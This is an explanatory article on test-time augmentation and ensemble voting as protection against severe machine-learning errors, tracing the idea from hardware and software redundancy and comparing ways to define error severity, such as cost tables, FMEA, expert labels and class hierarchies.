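# Test-time augmentation and ensemble voting as protection against severe errors in machine learning

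## Background: redundancy, ensembles and transformed inputs

Test-time augmentation runs a trained machine-learning model on several transformed copies of one input and combines the outputs into a single answer. The transformations are usually mild, such as mirroring a photograph left to right, enlarging it by a few per cent, or cropping it towards one corner. It is one of many methods that combine several predictions about the same case by averaging or voting. These methods are all based on the older engineering idea of redundancy, in which a system does the same job more than once so that a fault in one place need not reach the output.

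Test-time augmentation changes the inputs to a model and leaves the model itself unchanged. It can be confused with data augmentation, which usually means adding transformed copies of examples to the training set, and with test-time adaptation, which changes the model in response to new inputs.

### One classifier, three views

Take a model that sorts photographs of skin lesions into two classes, melanoma (a dangerous cancer) and benign. For each photograph it gives a probability for each class. A view is one transformed copy of the input, and the untouched photograph can count as a view too. Suppose that the model gives these invented probabilities for three views of a single lesion:

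| View | Melanoma | Benign | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.45 | 0.55 | Benign |
| Mirrored copy | 0.40 | 0.60 | Benign |
| Enlarged copy | 0.95 | 0.05 | Melanoma |

A hard vote counts the chosen answers, so benign wins by two to one. A soft vote averages the probabilities, so melanoma wins with (0.45 + 0.40 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.60 against 0.40 for benign. The results differ because a hard vote ignores margins and gives a prediction at 0.55 the same weight as one at 0.95, while in a soft vote one confident prediction can outweigh two less confident ones.

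Which rule did better depends on the lesion. If it is a melanoma, the hard vote overruled the only view that was classified correctly. If it is benign, the soft vote followed the one view that was badly misclassified. The hard vote's mistake may leave a cancer untreated, while the soft vote's mistake leads to an unnecessary biopsy.

The general recipe is short. *Understanding Test-Time Augmentation* (2024) writes it, for a model h and m views x̃₁ to x̃ₘ of an input, as

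ỹ = h(x̃₁) + h(x̃₂) + … + h(x̃ₘ).

Dividing the sum by m gives an average and does not change which class scores highest. The same paper calls the theoretical analysis of the method insufficient, although the method has proved useful in many experiments. The classifier in *Analysis of skin lesion images with deep learning* (2021), for example, crops a picture to each of its four corners, enlarges slightly, and uses each crop both as it is and mirrored, which makes eight altered copies. It then gives the ordinary prediction a weight of 0.4 and the average over the eight copies a weight of 0.6, so each altered copy has a weight of only 0.075.

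### Where the members come from

Each contributor to a combined output is a member, and the set of members is an ensemble. Views are one source of members. They are easy to add because test-time augmentation needs no change to the model and no further data, as Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020) point out in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*. However, they increase computing time, since ten views require ten runs of the model.

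Members can also be separate models that do the same task. Developers train several networks from different random starting values, on differently drawn samples of the training data, or with different architectures, and run all of them on the same input. This takes more computation and memory, because ten models need ten rounds of training and ten sets of parameters in memory, as well as ten runs for each case.

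Generative models, such as the language models behind chatbots, offer another source of variety. A language model produces text piece by piece and can draw each piece at random from a probability distribution, so asking the same model the same question ten times may produce ten different lines of reasoning and several different answers. Each sampled answer is a member of the ensemble, and the members differ only because of the random sampling.

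A developer can combine these sources, for instance by running five models on eight views each and averaging the forty outputs. But the forty outputs are far from independent. A model processes a mirrored photograph with the same parameters as the original, so anything it never learned is missing from both runs.

### Voting in hardware and software

Engineers met the same problem first with electronic parts that break. Triple modular redundancy, the standard form of hardware voting, gives the same input to three identical modules and passes on whichever output at least two of them produce. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, credited the underlying idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who had called the voting device a "majority organ", and analysed it for computers in space and military service. Let each module work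 with probability R_M, let the modules fail independently, and let the voting circuit never fail. The system works when all three modules work or when exactly one fails, so its reliability is

R = R_M³ + 3R_M²(1 − R_M) = 3R_M² − 2R_M³.

If each module works 90% of the time, the formula gives a system that works 97.2% of the time, and failures drop from 100 in a thousand to 28. With modules that work 99% of the time, failures drop from 10 in a thousand to about 0.3. Voting makes no difference at 50%, and below that it makes the system less reliable than a single module. Modules that work 40% of the time, for example, give a system that works about 35% of the time. Lyons and Vanderkulk concluded that redundancy greatly improves a system that is already reliable but can make an unreliable one worse.

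In their computers, it therefore mattered where the vote took place. They considered a machine that had to run for as long as its mean time to failure, which gave it a 37% chance of finishing. By the formula above, tripling the whole machine would lower that chance to about 31%. Splitting it into 67 modules and tripling each one raised the chance to 95%, assuming voting circuits that were 99.9% reliable, and required about 3.2 times the original equipment. Dividing the machine further helped up to roughly 1,000 modules, after which failures in the voting circuits offset the gain.

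A classifier's reliability varies with the input. A model that is right on 99% of all photographs may be right on only 40% of some unusual type. A majority vote among such models would help on the common cases and hurt on the unusual ones, even if the models erred independently.

In a survey of computer designs, NASA described triple modular redundancy as a popular scheme. Three identical modules protect against a part that wears out or breaks, but not against a design mistake, because all three share it. Software does not wear out, so all of its faults are design faults. If one copy of a program produces a wrong output, other copies given the same input will normally produce the same wrong output.

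From 1977, Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write N versions of a program from one specification without contact with each other. The versions run in parallel on identical inputs, and a voter passes on the majority's result if there is a majority. Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, a progress report to NASA, describes two uses for such versions. With three or more, the system can outvote a faulty version and keep running. With two, it can detect a disagreement but not settle it, so it hands control to a backup, which is enough where a failure is dangerous only if nobody notices it. Both uses rely on the teams making mistakes independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption with 27 programs in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*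 and found that it did not hold.

Writing a program several times is also expensive. Ammann and Knight (1988), in *Data diversity*, proposed keeping a single program and varying its input. They started from the familiar fact that a program may pass extensive tests and fail on one odd combination of values, yet work on values very close to it. The inputs on which a program fails form what they called failure regions. Shifting an input slightly without altering its meaning, which they called re-expression, may move it outside the failure region. For example, a sensor reading can be moved anywhere within the sensor's tolerance, and a program that uses only the relative positions of points can accept the same points after a rotation.

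Ammann and Knight built two designs on this idea. In N-copy programming, N copies of a program run in parallel, each on a differently re-expressed input, and a voter combines the results. Replacing the program with a trained classifier and the re-expressed inputs with views gives test-time augmentation, which came into use in deep learning decades later. In the retry block, the program runs once and a separate acceptance test checks the result. The system re-expresses the input and runs the program again only if the result fails the test.

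Their pilot study measured only retry blocks, so it gives no direct evidence about voting, but it does show when re-expression can help. The programs processed radar tracks, and re-expression moved every radar point to a random place on a small circle around its original position. Knight's report gives estimates for seven known faults, assuming a perfect acceptance test. Four of the faults caused no failures at any setting, including one retry with the smallest circle. With three retries and the largest circle, the other three caused failures at 3%, 7% and 75% of their original rates.

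Maps of the failure regions suggest that their size explains the difference. A small shift easily moves an input out of a tiny region but usually leaves it inside a large one. A grid spacing of 0.2 was fine enough to map the region for the fault that persisted, but one of the faults that disappeared required a spacing of one millionth. At these resolutions, neither region contained any working points.

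The report includes a simple model of this. Let p be the probability that the program fails on its first run, and let Q be the probability that a re-expressed input fails given that the original did. After n retries the probability of failure is p × Qⁿ. Because Q differs from input to input, the improvement depends on the average of Qⁿ. Suppose that half of all failures have Q = 0 and the other half have Q = 1. One retry then halves the failure rate, and further retries don't reduce it. For an image classifier, Q = 0 corresponds to a mistake caused by how the picture happens to be framed, which goes away when the picture shifts, while Q = 1 corresponds to a kind of lesion that the model never learned to recognise in any orientation.

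Varied inputs can also help detect errors. Knight, Ammann and Santos, in *The Effectiveness of Data Diversity As An Error Detection*, treated unexpected differences between the outputs on related inputs as a sign of error. Like a comparison of two program versions, this method misses errors that affect every output in the same way.

### Voting in machine learning

Machine learning researchers adopted ensembles mainly to improve accuracy. Bagging, an early family of methods, trains each member on a random resample of the training data. Boosting, another early family, trains members one after another, emphasizing the examples that earlier members got wrong.

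Transformed inputs became routine in image recognition with the deep networks of the 2010s, though papers often treated them as a minor detail. Shanmugam and colleagues cite the network of Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues as an early example. It took five patches from each picture, added their mirror images, and averaged the probabilities over all ten. Two years later, *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) used 144 crops per picture and seven separately trained networks, or 1,008 network runs for one answer. It measured top-5 error, the share of pictures whose true label is missing from the model's five best guesses. On validation data, using 144 crops with one network lowered the error by 2.18 percentage points to 7.89%, and adding the other six networks lowered it to 6.67%. The paper notes that beyond a reasonable number of crops, more add little. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale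 Image Recognition* (2014) tried 150 crops for comparison and concluded that the gain would not justify the computing time in practice.

Top-5 error counts every miss equally, even when the model labels a picture of one dog breed as five other breeds. This is reasonable in a contest, but it makes top-5 error a poor measure of harm.

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) helped popularize a different use for ensembles, which was to estimate how sure a network should be of its answer. Combinations of neural networks, or deep ensembles, were already known to improve predictions. The paper claimed to be the first to study them as a source of uncertainty estimates and to compare them with the leading approximate Bayesian methods, which use a distribution of possible network parameters. After this, researchers could use the spread among an ensemble's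 members as information in itself, much as software engineers had used disagreement between two versions of a program.

With language models, the votes in an ensemble can come from repeated samples of a single model. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompted a model to write out its reasoning before answering, sampled many such chains for the same question, and took a majority vote over the final answers. They described the method as a "self-ensemble" on top of a single model. It relies on the hypothesis that correct chains of reasoning, even when they differ, lead to the same answer more often than faulty ones do. Voting raised accuracy on arithmetic and commonsense benchmarks. On some questions, however, most samples may reach the same wrong answer, which the vote then selects.

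### The average and the worst

Nearly all of these results concern errors in general, and the total can fall even when some correct predictions become wrong. Earlier work had mostly reported the net gain, but Shanmugam and colleagues looked at individual predictions. They averaged a standard network's outputs over 30 views of each picture in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy rose, but a little over a third of the predicted labels that averaging changed were wrong afterwards.

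Suppose a model reads 10,000 scans and makes 500 errors, of which 20 are missed cancers and the rest are minor. An ensemble reads the same scans and makes 400 errors. Accuracy has risen from 95% to 96%, but the ensemble could have missed 5 cancers, the same 20, or 30. If the model missed the 20 cancers because they look like nothing in its training data, they may well be the hardest errors to correct, since other models and other views of the scans are likely to miss them too. Evidence that averaging and voting raise accuracy therefore does not show that they reduce severe errors.

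## What makes a failure severe

To compare a model with an ensemble on severe errors, researchers need a rule for deciding which errors are severe. A severe failure is an error that would cause serious harm if someone acted on it. A severity scale or a table of penalties for each type of error defines what counts as serious. Researchers have to write it before they see any results, because afterwards they could choose a definition that favors the system they prefer. The severe-error rate is the number of severe failures divided by the total number of cases the system handled.

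The severity of a wrong answer depends largely on what happens next. A missed tumour is severe because it can go untreated. A false alarm that leads to a biopsy seldom does lasting damage, so it would count as minor on most scales. The same false alarm would be severe in a clinic that operated based on the alarm alone.

Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) draw a similar contrast between two misread road signs in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*. A car that reads a 20 km/h limit as 70 may accelerate to a dangerous speed. A car that mistakes a school crossing sign for a cycles crossing sign still receives a warning, so the mistake does little harm.

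### Severe, rare, confident and unusual

Severe errors can be common, and Gao and colleagues list both of these sign mistakes among the frequent ones. A severe error can also be rare overall but almost certain on a particular case. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put 200 radiology questions to 34 language models. When the models answered without reference material, 12% of their answers were wrong in a way that could harm a patient. On each of the 15 worst questions, between 53% and 97% of the models gave such an answer, so voting among them could hardly have helped.

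The severity of an error is separate from the model's confidence in it. A model can be 99% sure that a school crossing sign is a cycles crossing sign, and the mistake is still harmless. If a model calls a melanoma benign with a probability of 0.51, its low confidence helps the patient only if it prompts someone to check. Wind and colleagues therefore count harmful errors and confident harmful errors separately.

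An error's severity depends on the harm it would do, not on how unusual the input is. A model may mistake one harmless kind of mole for another in a blurred, tilted photograph, which is a minor error. It may also make a severe error by misreading a 20 km/h sign that is clean, well lit and typical of thousands in the training data. Tests on unusual inputs are useful for finding errors, but someone still has to judge the harm each error would do.

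### Cost tables and expected cost

A cost table has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and every cell holds the cost of that combination. For tumour detection it might look like this, with invented costs:

| | Predicted tumour | Predicted no tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour present | 0 | 100 |
| No tumour | 1 | 0 |

In the table, a missed tumour is a hundred times worse than a false alarm. If the threshold for "severe" is 100, only missed tumours are severe failures.

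Let C_ij be the cost when the true class is i and the prediction is j, and let P_ij be the share of all cases with that combination. The expected cost per case is then

expected cost = Σ_i Σ_j C_ij × P_ij.

Suppose a single model and an ensemble each handle the same 10,000 cases. A minor error has a weight of 1 and a severe error has a weight of 100.

| | Single model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 300 | 200 |
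| Severe errors | 30 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 98% |
| Severe-error rate | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Cost of minor errors | 270 | 160 |
| Cost of severe errors | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Total cost | 3,270 | 4,160 |

The ensemble makes a third fewer errors, but its errors cost 27% more in total. It removes 110 minor errors and adds 10 severe ones, and the 10 severe errors cost more than nine times as much as the 110 minor ones.

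The same arithmetic also applies to a single decision. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues, 2021) uses a textbook rule that multiplies the loss from each possible outcome by the model's probability for it and picks the answer with the lowest total. Suppose a model gives a scan a 5% chance of showing a tumour, and missing a tumour has a loss of 100 while a false alarm has a loss of 1. The expected loss is 0.05 × 100 = 5 for answering "no tumour" and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for answering "tumour". The rule therefore picks "tumour", even though the model gives a 95% probability that there is none. This choice is only sensible if the model's 5% estimate is roughly right.

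A cost table assigns the same cost to a mistake whatever the circumstances. A 20 km/h sign that a car misreads as 70 gets the same cost outside a school at midday as on an empty industrial road at night. The table also lets minor harms add up without limit, so a hundred false alarms can count as much as one missed tumour. And it grows quickly with the number of classes. The German traffic sign collection that Gao and colleagues used has 43 classes, so someone has to assign a cost to each of 1,806 possible mistakes.

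### Failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers arrive at such numbers through failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They list every way a system can fail, along with the causes and effects of each failure. They then rate each one for its probability, its severity and the chance of detecting it before it does harm.

Gao and colleagues' worksheet for sign recognition has eight entries, including misreading a sign, giving no output, answering too late and losing the camera image. This breadth is the method's main advantage, since a table that assigns a penalty to each pair of true and predicted classes can't account for late answers.

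For misread signs, they calculated risk as probability times severity, leaving out detection because the car acts on its camera images in real time. They scored possible mistakes 0 if they posed no safety risk (level 0), 1 if the effects were minor and an accident was unlikely (level 1), and 10 if a serious accident was possible (level 2). Adding up the risk over all pairs of signs gives the expected-cost formula, with severity scores as costs. On 6,315 test images, AlexNet, the network of Krizhevsky and colleagues, made 45 errors at level 2 and 155 at level 1, so its risk score was (450 + 155) / 6,315, or about 0.096 per image. The 45 level 2 errors account for three quarters of that score, but they would account for little more than a third if the levels were scored 0, 1 and 2.

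A drawback of multiplying probability by severity is that two mistakes get the same score when one is ten times as harmful as the other but a tenth as frequent. The probabilities also come from test images, so a dangerous confusion that does not occur among them adds nothing to the risk score.

The severity ratings can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues assigned the ratings in their matrix themselves, putting a stop sign misread as "go right" at level 0 and one misread as a 60 km/h limit at level 2. The level 0 rating is hard to defend, because a car that turns right without stopping can hit crossing traffic.

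Mori, Brown and Peters (2023), in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, based a severity scale on German traffic law. They grouped objects by what the rules require of a driver who meets them. Where that left the order open, they ranked breaches by the heaviest penalty in the official catalogue. Penalties typically rise from a plain infraction, through hindering other people, to damaging property, and negligent injury is a crime. The scale has the advantage that developers did not invent it, but it separated few errors by severity. Mori and colleagues counted most confusions between legal categories as critical because they led directly to a breach, and found only two cases in which a wrong category would merely be a cautious estimate.

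### Labels from experts

Where no law ranks the mistakes, experts can label each possible wrong answer. Wind and colleagues did this for their benchmark, RadSaFE-200, which has 200 multiple-choice questions with 865 answer options in total. A board-certified radiologist labeled each option before any model received the questions. An option counted as high-risk if acting on it could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. A stricter label, "unsafe", covered options that directly support an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation. The radiologist labeled 33% of the options high-risk and 10% unsafe.

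One question describes a newborn girl with an underdeveloped right lung and an abnormal vessel. The correct answer is scimitar syndrome. Two of the wrong answers are labelled high-risk because each would lead to a different treatment. The third is not, because it names an overlapping condition that would not by itself change her care. A table rating the severity of each misdiagnosis could record the same judgement, but a label on the individual question can also account for the patient's age, history and symptoms.

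Wind and colleagues had a second radiologist relabel all 865 options to test how much the labels depended on who assigned them. The second radiologist used the same written rules and did not see the original labels. The two radiologists agreed on whether the high-risk label applied for 59.8% of the options. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.29. For the unsafe label, they agreed on 79.4% of the options, but kappa was only 0.22, because two people who both rarely use a label will agree on most options by chance.

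The second radiologist accepted 269 of the 289 high-risk labels and added about 330 more, which raised the share of high-risk options to 69%. The two readers largely agreed on the worst answers, but the second applied the label more widely. Wind and colleagues attribute this to experience, since the second reader was not board-certified, though two readers are too few to rule out a difference in personal caution. Severe-error rates under the two sets of labels measure different things. The second set treats most wrong answers as high-risk, so its severe-error rate is closer to a plain error rate.

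Labels of this kind also need a closed list of answers, because nobody can label in advance everything a model might write in a free-text report. If a model gives no valid answer, this benchmark counts the response as wrong but never as a high-risk error, even though a missing answer could delay treatment in practice.

### Distance in a class hierarchy

Computer vision researchers have often based severity on a class hierarchy rather than asking people about harm. The hierarchy is a tree that groups classes into broader and broader categories, such as spaniel, dog, mammal and animal. The severity of a mistake is the height in the tree of the lowest category that contains both the true class and the predicted one. Confusing two breeds of spaniel therefore scores low, while confusing a spaniel with a lorry scores high.

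*Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) revived this measure for deep learning and credited it to the papers that introduced ImageNet. The organisers of the ImageNet contest had dropped it years earlier because it ranked the entries in the same order as ordinary error rates. Bertinetto and colleagues looked at the mistakes alone and found a trend those rankings had hidden. Well-known networks had come to make far fewer mistakes over the years, but the severity of the remaining mistakes had hardly changed.

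They then trained networks to make milder mistakes, with mixed results. On a part of ImageNet with 608 classes, a standard network was wrong on 31.6% of the pictures, and its mistakes had an average severity of 6.97. One modified network lowered this average to 6.58 but was wrong on 37.2% of the pictures. Averaged over all pictures, with correct answers counting as zero, severity rose from 2.20 to 2.45.

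Karthik and colleagues found that the modified networks made about as many high-severity mistakes as before but more mild ones, which lowered the average severity because it was taken over mistakes only. Similarly, the single model in the worked example could halve the severe share of its errors, from 10% to 5%, by making 300 extra minor errors. The severe-error rate therefore divides by all cases. *Hier-COS* (2025) makes the same criticism and adds that lopsided trees distort the score, since even the mildest confusion of a class without close relatives gets a high score.

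A more basic problem is that distance in a tree measures difference in meaning, which may not match the harm a mistake causes. Bertinetto and colleagues motivate their work with a car that mistakes a person for a tree, which is plainly worse than mistaking a lamppost for one. But WordNet, the dictionary behind the ImageNet hierarchy, groups people and trees under organisms and puts lampposts under artefacts, so the lamppost mistake scores as more severe. In a natural tree of the road signs, the 20 and 70 km/h limits are siblings, and so are the two crossing signs, so confusing the signs in either pair gets the lowest possible severity score.

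Distance is also the same in both directions, so it gives a missed tumour and a false alarm equal weight. Mori and colleagues point out that mistaking a child for a dog may be worse than the reverse. This symmetry also affects individual decisions. Karthik and colleagues proved that costs taken from a tree never overturn an answer to which the model gives more than 50% probability, whereas the costs in the tumour table above overturned one at 95%.

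The measure works better where specialists build the tree around clinical differences. Bozorgpour et al. (2026), in *HemaHier*, grade mistakes about bone-marrow cells this way. Mistaking a cell for one at the next stage of maturation is the mildest error, and placing it in the wrong lineage is the most severe. *H²EDL* (2026) contrasts two mistakes about skin lesions, confusing two subtypes of mole and calling a melanoma benign. A tree could separate these mistakes by severity if its top branches divided dangerous lesions from harmless ones. A tree sorted by cell type might not, because melanomas and moles both grow from pigment cells.

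Training a network on a tree built around harm may be difficult, however. When Bertinetto and colleagues trained networks on a hierarchy with randomly shuffled classes, the mistakes were far more severe, as measured by that hierarchy, than with the real one. They concluded that a network learns an ordering of mistakes more easily when it matches how things look. Melanomas can look much like moles, so the most harmful confusion in diagnosing them may also be among the hardest to train a network to avoid.

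### The objection that severity is subjective

All of these methods depend on human judgement, and two radiologists using the same written rules disagreed on four in ten options. A sceptic could conclude that severity scores are too subjective for choosing between systems, and that researchers should keep to accuracy, which anyone can measure.

Measuring accuracy also implies a cost table, one in which every error has the same cost, so a missed tumour counts as much as a false alarm. Hardly anyone would defend that table if they saw it written out. But this does not show that 100 is the right cost for a missed tumour, and the number chosen can determine whether the single model or the ensemble has the lower total cost. With the scores of 1 and 10 that Gao and colleagues used for road signs, the single model in the worked example has a total cost of 570 and the ensemble 560, so the ensemble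 is slightly better.

The two systems do equal harm overall when a severe error is 11 times as bad as a minor one. Doctors who disagree about whether a missed tumour is 50 or 500 times as bad as a false alarm may still agree that it is more than 11 times as bad, and therefore that the single model is better. No such judgement is needed when one system makes fewer errors at every level of severity, because it does less harm whatever positive weights the levels are given. Readers can check this only if researchers publish the number of errors at each level, as *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) does with histograms for five image collections. Its method made fewer high-severity mistakes than the competing methods on four of the collections and slightly more than one of them on the fifth.

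When experts disagree about which errors belong at which level, publishing counts does not help, but researchers can score both systems under each expert's labels. If the ensemble has the lower severe-error rate under both the strict and the generous labels, the disagreement does not affect the choice between the two systems.

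## Averaging predictions over transformed inputs

Test-time augmentation is easy to try, but its effect on severe errors depends heavily on which transformations the developer chooses and how the model was trained.

### The procedure

The developer first picks the transformations, such as flips, crops, enlargements, and changes in brightness or contrast. For a language model, the transformation can be a paraphrase of the prompt. The program can apply the same set of transformations, for example eight, to every picture, or draw new ones at random for each picture.

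After running the model on every view, most programs average the outputs, but not always the same quantity. According to *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning* (2022), practitioners typically average probabilities. Shanmugam and colleagues average logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. The two methods can give noticeably different answers when the views disagree. For the skin lesion in the background section, averaging the three probabilities gave 0.60 for melanoma. Averaging the logits and converting the result to a probability gives 0.69, because a very confident view has an extreme logit and pulls the average further.

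Segmentation, in which a model marks the pixels that belong to each object, needs one more step. The outline that a model draws on a mirrored picture is itself mirrored, so the program has to flip it back before averaging. For K views the result is

ŷ(x) = (1/K) × Σₖ Tₖ⁻¹( f( Tₖ(x) ) ),

where Tₖ is the k-th transformation, f is the model and Tₖ⁻¹ reverses the transformation. Butoi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *FleXray*, use this formula for a model that outlines 60 kinds of bones and organs in X-ray images. Changes of contrast or sharpness leave every organ where it was, so for them the reverse step does nothing.

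Sometimes the labels need reversing too. If a model had separate labels for the left and right thigh bones, it would swap them on a mirrored X-ray, and the program would have to swap them back. FleXray has a single label for both thigh bones, which avoids the problem.

### Transformations that change the right answer

Averaging predictions over transformed inputs assumes that each transformation preserves the right answer, apart from changes of position that the program can undo, and that the transformed input still resembles the model's training data.

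Mirroring a road sign can change its correct label or produce an image unlike any the model was trained on. The mirror image of a "go right" sign is a "go left" sign, so a model that classifies both perfectly will give conflicting predictions, and averaging them will produce a tie. The mirror image of a 20 km/h sign is not a real sign. Its correct label is arguably still 20, but a model that has never seen reversed digits may predict anything.

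Cropping can remove what the model should find. Suppose a model gives a melanoma probability of 0.9 when the lesion is in the frame and 0.1 when it is not. If the lesion is near one edge of the photograph and only two of five crops include it, the average is (2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.1) / 5 = 0.42, so the combined answer is benign even though the model classified each crop correctly. Because cropping cannot add a lesion to a picture, this kind of mistake always leads towards missed disease.

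Whether a transformation is safe depends on the input. Plankton drifting past an underwater camera have no right way up, so a rotated picture shows the same species. Chen, Kyathanahally and colleagues (2024), in *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift*, included rotated views in their most robust classifier. It reached 83% accuracy on pictures from days outside its training collection. One simpler network fell from 92% in ordinary testing to 77% on such pictures. The 83% also reflects a different network design, special training and an ensemble of models, so it does not show how much the rotations contributed. Text is harder to transform safely. *Uncertainty-Aware Cross-Modal Remote Sensing Image-Text Retrieval via Evidential Learning* (2026) warns that replacing words with everyday synonyms can change the meaning of technical descriptions of satellite and aerial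 images.

### Variance and bias

Even when both assumptions hold, averaging removes only the part of an error that differs between views. Write the model's output on view i as y + b + vᵢ, where y is the right value, b is an error that all views share (the bias) and vᵢ is a deviation peculiar to that view. If the deviations have a mean of zero and a variance of s², and are uncorrelated with each other, the expected squared error of the average over m views is

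b² + s²/m.

With b = 0.3 and s = 0.2, a single view has an expected squared error of 0.13. Averaging 16 views lowers it to 0.0925, and adding more views cannot bring it below 0.09. Mistakes that depend on how a picture is framed come mostly from v, and mistakes on a kind of lesion the model never learned come mostly from b.

*Understanding Test-Time Augmentation* proves a weaker result that does not require uncorrelated deviations. The squared error of the average prediction is never greater than the average squared error of the individual views. Averaging can still do worse than using the original input alone, because the original may have a much smaller error than the other views. Suppose the error is 0.2 on the original and 0.4 on each of two altered copies. The average error is then about 0.33, and its square, 0.11, is below the views' average squared error of 0.12. But the original alone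 would have had a squared error of 0.04.

The paper also shows that the error of the average equals the views' average error minus their "ambiguity", the average squared distance between each view's output and the combined output. In the example, the ambiguity is about 0.009, too little to make up for two poor views. Good views give outputs that are individually accurate but differ from one another, which is hard to achieve with a single model.

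Bai, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?*, derive a similar trade-off for a task with two classes, where the original input and one altered view each get a vote. Let e₀ be the error rate on the original, e₁ the error rate on the altered view, and d the share of cases on which the two disagree. Their formula then simplifies to

change in risk = (e₁ − e₀)/2 − d/4.

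The second view therefore helps only if the disagreement rate is more than twice the amount by which its error rate exceeds the first view's. With error rates of 10% and 12% and disagreement on 6% of cases, the risk falls from 10% to 9.5%. However, this measure of risk counts a tie as a quarter of an error. If the system settled ties by coin toss, it would get half of them wrong, and its error rate would be 11%, midway between those of the two views. With only two views, the benefit comes from identifying doubtful cases, and it disappears if the system has to answer them anyway.

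*Test-Time Augmentation Meets Variational Bayes* (2024) conjectures that averaging may help little when the training data are clean, plentiful and drawn from the same source as the test data. According to the paper, the benefits should be larger when the training data leave the correct answer unclear, for instance because annotators gave the same example different labels.

### Corrected and corrupted predictions

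Shanmugam and colleagues averaged predictions over 30 views of each ImageNet image, combining two mirror settings, five crops and three levels of enlargement. Averaging raised accuracy but also made some correct predictions wrong. They traced these errors mostly to the crops and enlargements.

On ImageNet, crops shifted predictions towards small or off-centre objects, changing "palace" to "dome" for one picture. Many pictures contain objects from two classes, such as a piano and a trombone, so whether a change counted as a correction or a corruption depended on which object the official label named. Such mistakes are mostly harmless quirks of labelling, but enlargement also led to real confusions between similar classes. Leatherback turtles differ from terrapins partly in size, which an enlarged picture obscures, and the model mistook an Egyptian cat for a tabby when the enlarged view emphasised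 its fur.

On a dataset of 102 kinds of flowers, averaging helped some classes and hurt others. Roses gained the most, probably because any crop of a rose still shows the texture of its petals. Bougainvilleas lost the most. Many crops leave out the small white stamen that distinguishes them from other flowers. Overall accuracy still rose slightly. A small tumour in a large scan presents the same problem, since a crop can easily cut off the few pixels that matter.

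Shanmugam and colleagues then replaced the plain average with learned weights. If zₘ,c is the logit for class c on view m, the combined score for that class is

score(c) = Σₘ θₘ,c × zₘ,c,

where no weight θ may be negative. A simpler version gives each view one weight for all classes. They learned the weights from 40% of each test collection, chose between the two versions with another 10%, and measured accuracy on the remaining half. On the flowers, a small network called MobileNetV2 scored 90.3% without extra views, 90.5% with plain averaging and 92.6% with learned weights. On ImageNet the weights made less difference. ResNet-50, a larger network, scored 75.8% without extra views, 76.9% with plain averaging and 76.8% with learned weights.

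The weights also show which views were harmful or useless. On ImageNet, the views enlarged by 10% had a weight of zero for every network. With a wider choice of 128 transformations, 91 had a weight of zero for ResNet-50, so the program could skip those runs.

Giving each class its own weight in each view could in principle protect a dangerous class from crops that hide it, but these weights need many labelled examples of each class. On ImageNet, with about 25 examples per class for learning the weights, the method consistently selected one weight per view. Rare diseases are likely to have too few examples as well. The training objective, cross-entropy, also penalises a given low probability for the right class equally whether that class is a harmless mole or a melanoma.

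*Understanding Test-Time Augmentation* derives a formula for the best weights from a matrix that records how the errors of each pair of views are correlated. The formula requires inverting this matrix. According to the paper, this generally works badly for views of a single model, because their errors are so similar that the matrix is close to having no inverse. This similarity also makes many views redundant. In a small simulation with errors correlated at 0.99, about half the time removing a transformation did not increase the combined error.

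### Learning which views to use

A related line of research searches for the list of views itself, rather than weighting a given list. *Greedy Policy Search* (Molchanov, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2020) starts with an empty list and a pool of about 1,000 candidates, each a short sequence of transformations. It runs the model once on the validation images under each candidate and stores the predictions, so the search needs no further runs of the model. It then repeatedly adds the candidate that most improves the average of the predictions selected so far, until the list reaches the desired length.

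The measure used to choose views affects the results. Molchanov and colleagues first tried accuracy, but it was too noisy to guide the search. Calibrated log-likelihood worked better. This is the average logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, after a single adjustment to the model's overall confidence. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, one network reached 82.2% accuracy with views chosen by calibrated log-likelihood and 81.2% with views chosen by accuracy.

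This suggests that choosing views by their severe-error rate would be difficult. The search on CIFAR-100 used 5,000 validation images. At a severe-error rate of 0.3%, that set would contain about 15 severe errors, so chance differences in a few cases could determine which view is chosen. Log-likelihood is a partial substitute because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily, though it doesn't account for how harmful they are. The penalty for giving the right answer a probability of 0.01 is about five times the penalty for giving it 0.4.

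*Understanding Test-Time Augmentation* concludes from its theory that developers should train with the transformations they plan to use later. However, the transformations used in training are not always the best ones at test time. Molchanov and colleagues found that one network did better with simple enlargements, crops and flips than with the more varied transformations from its training. Choosing transformations by search does not always help either. When Shanmugam and colleagues limited greedy search to three views, it raised accuracy for nine of ten combinations of network and image collection but lowered MobileNetV2's accuracy on the flowers from 90.3% to 88.3%.

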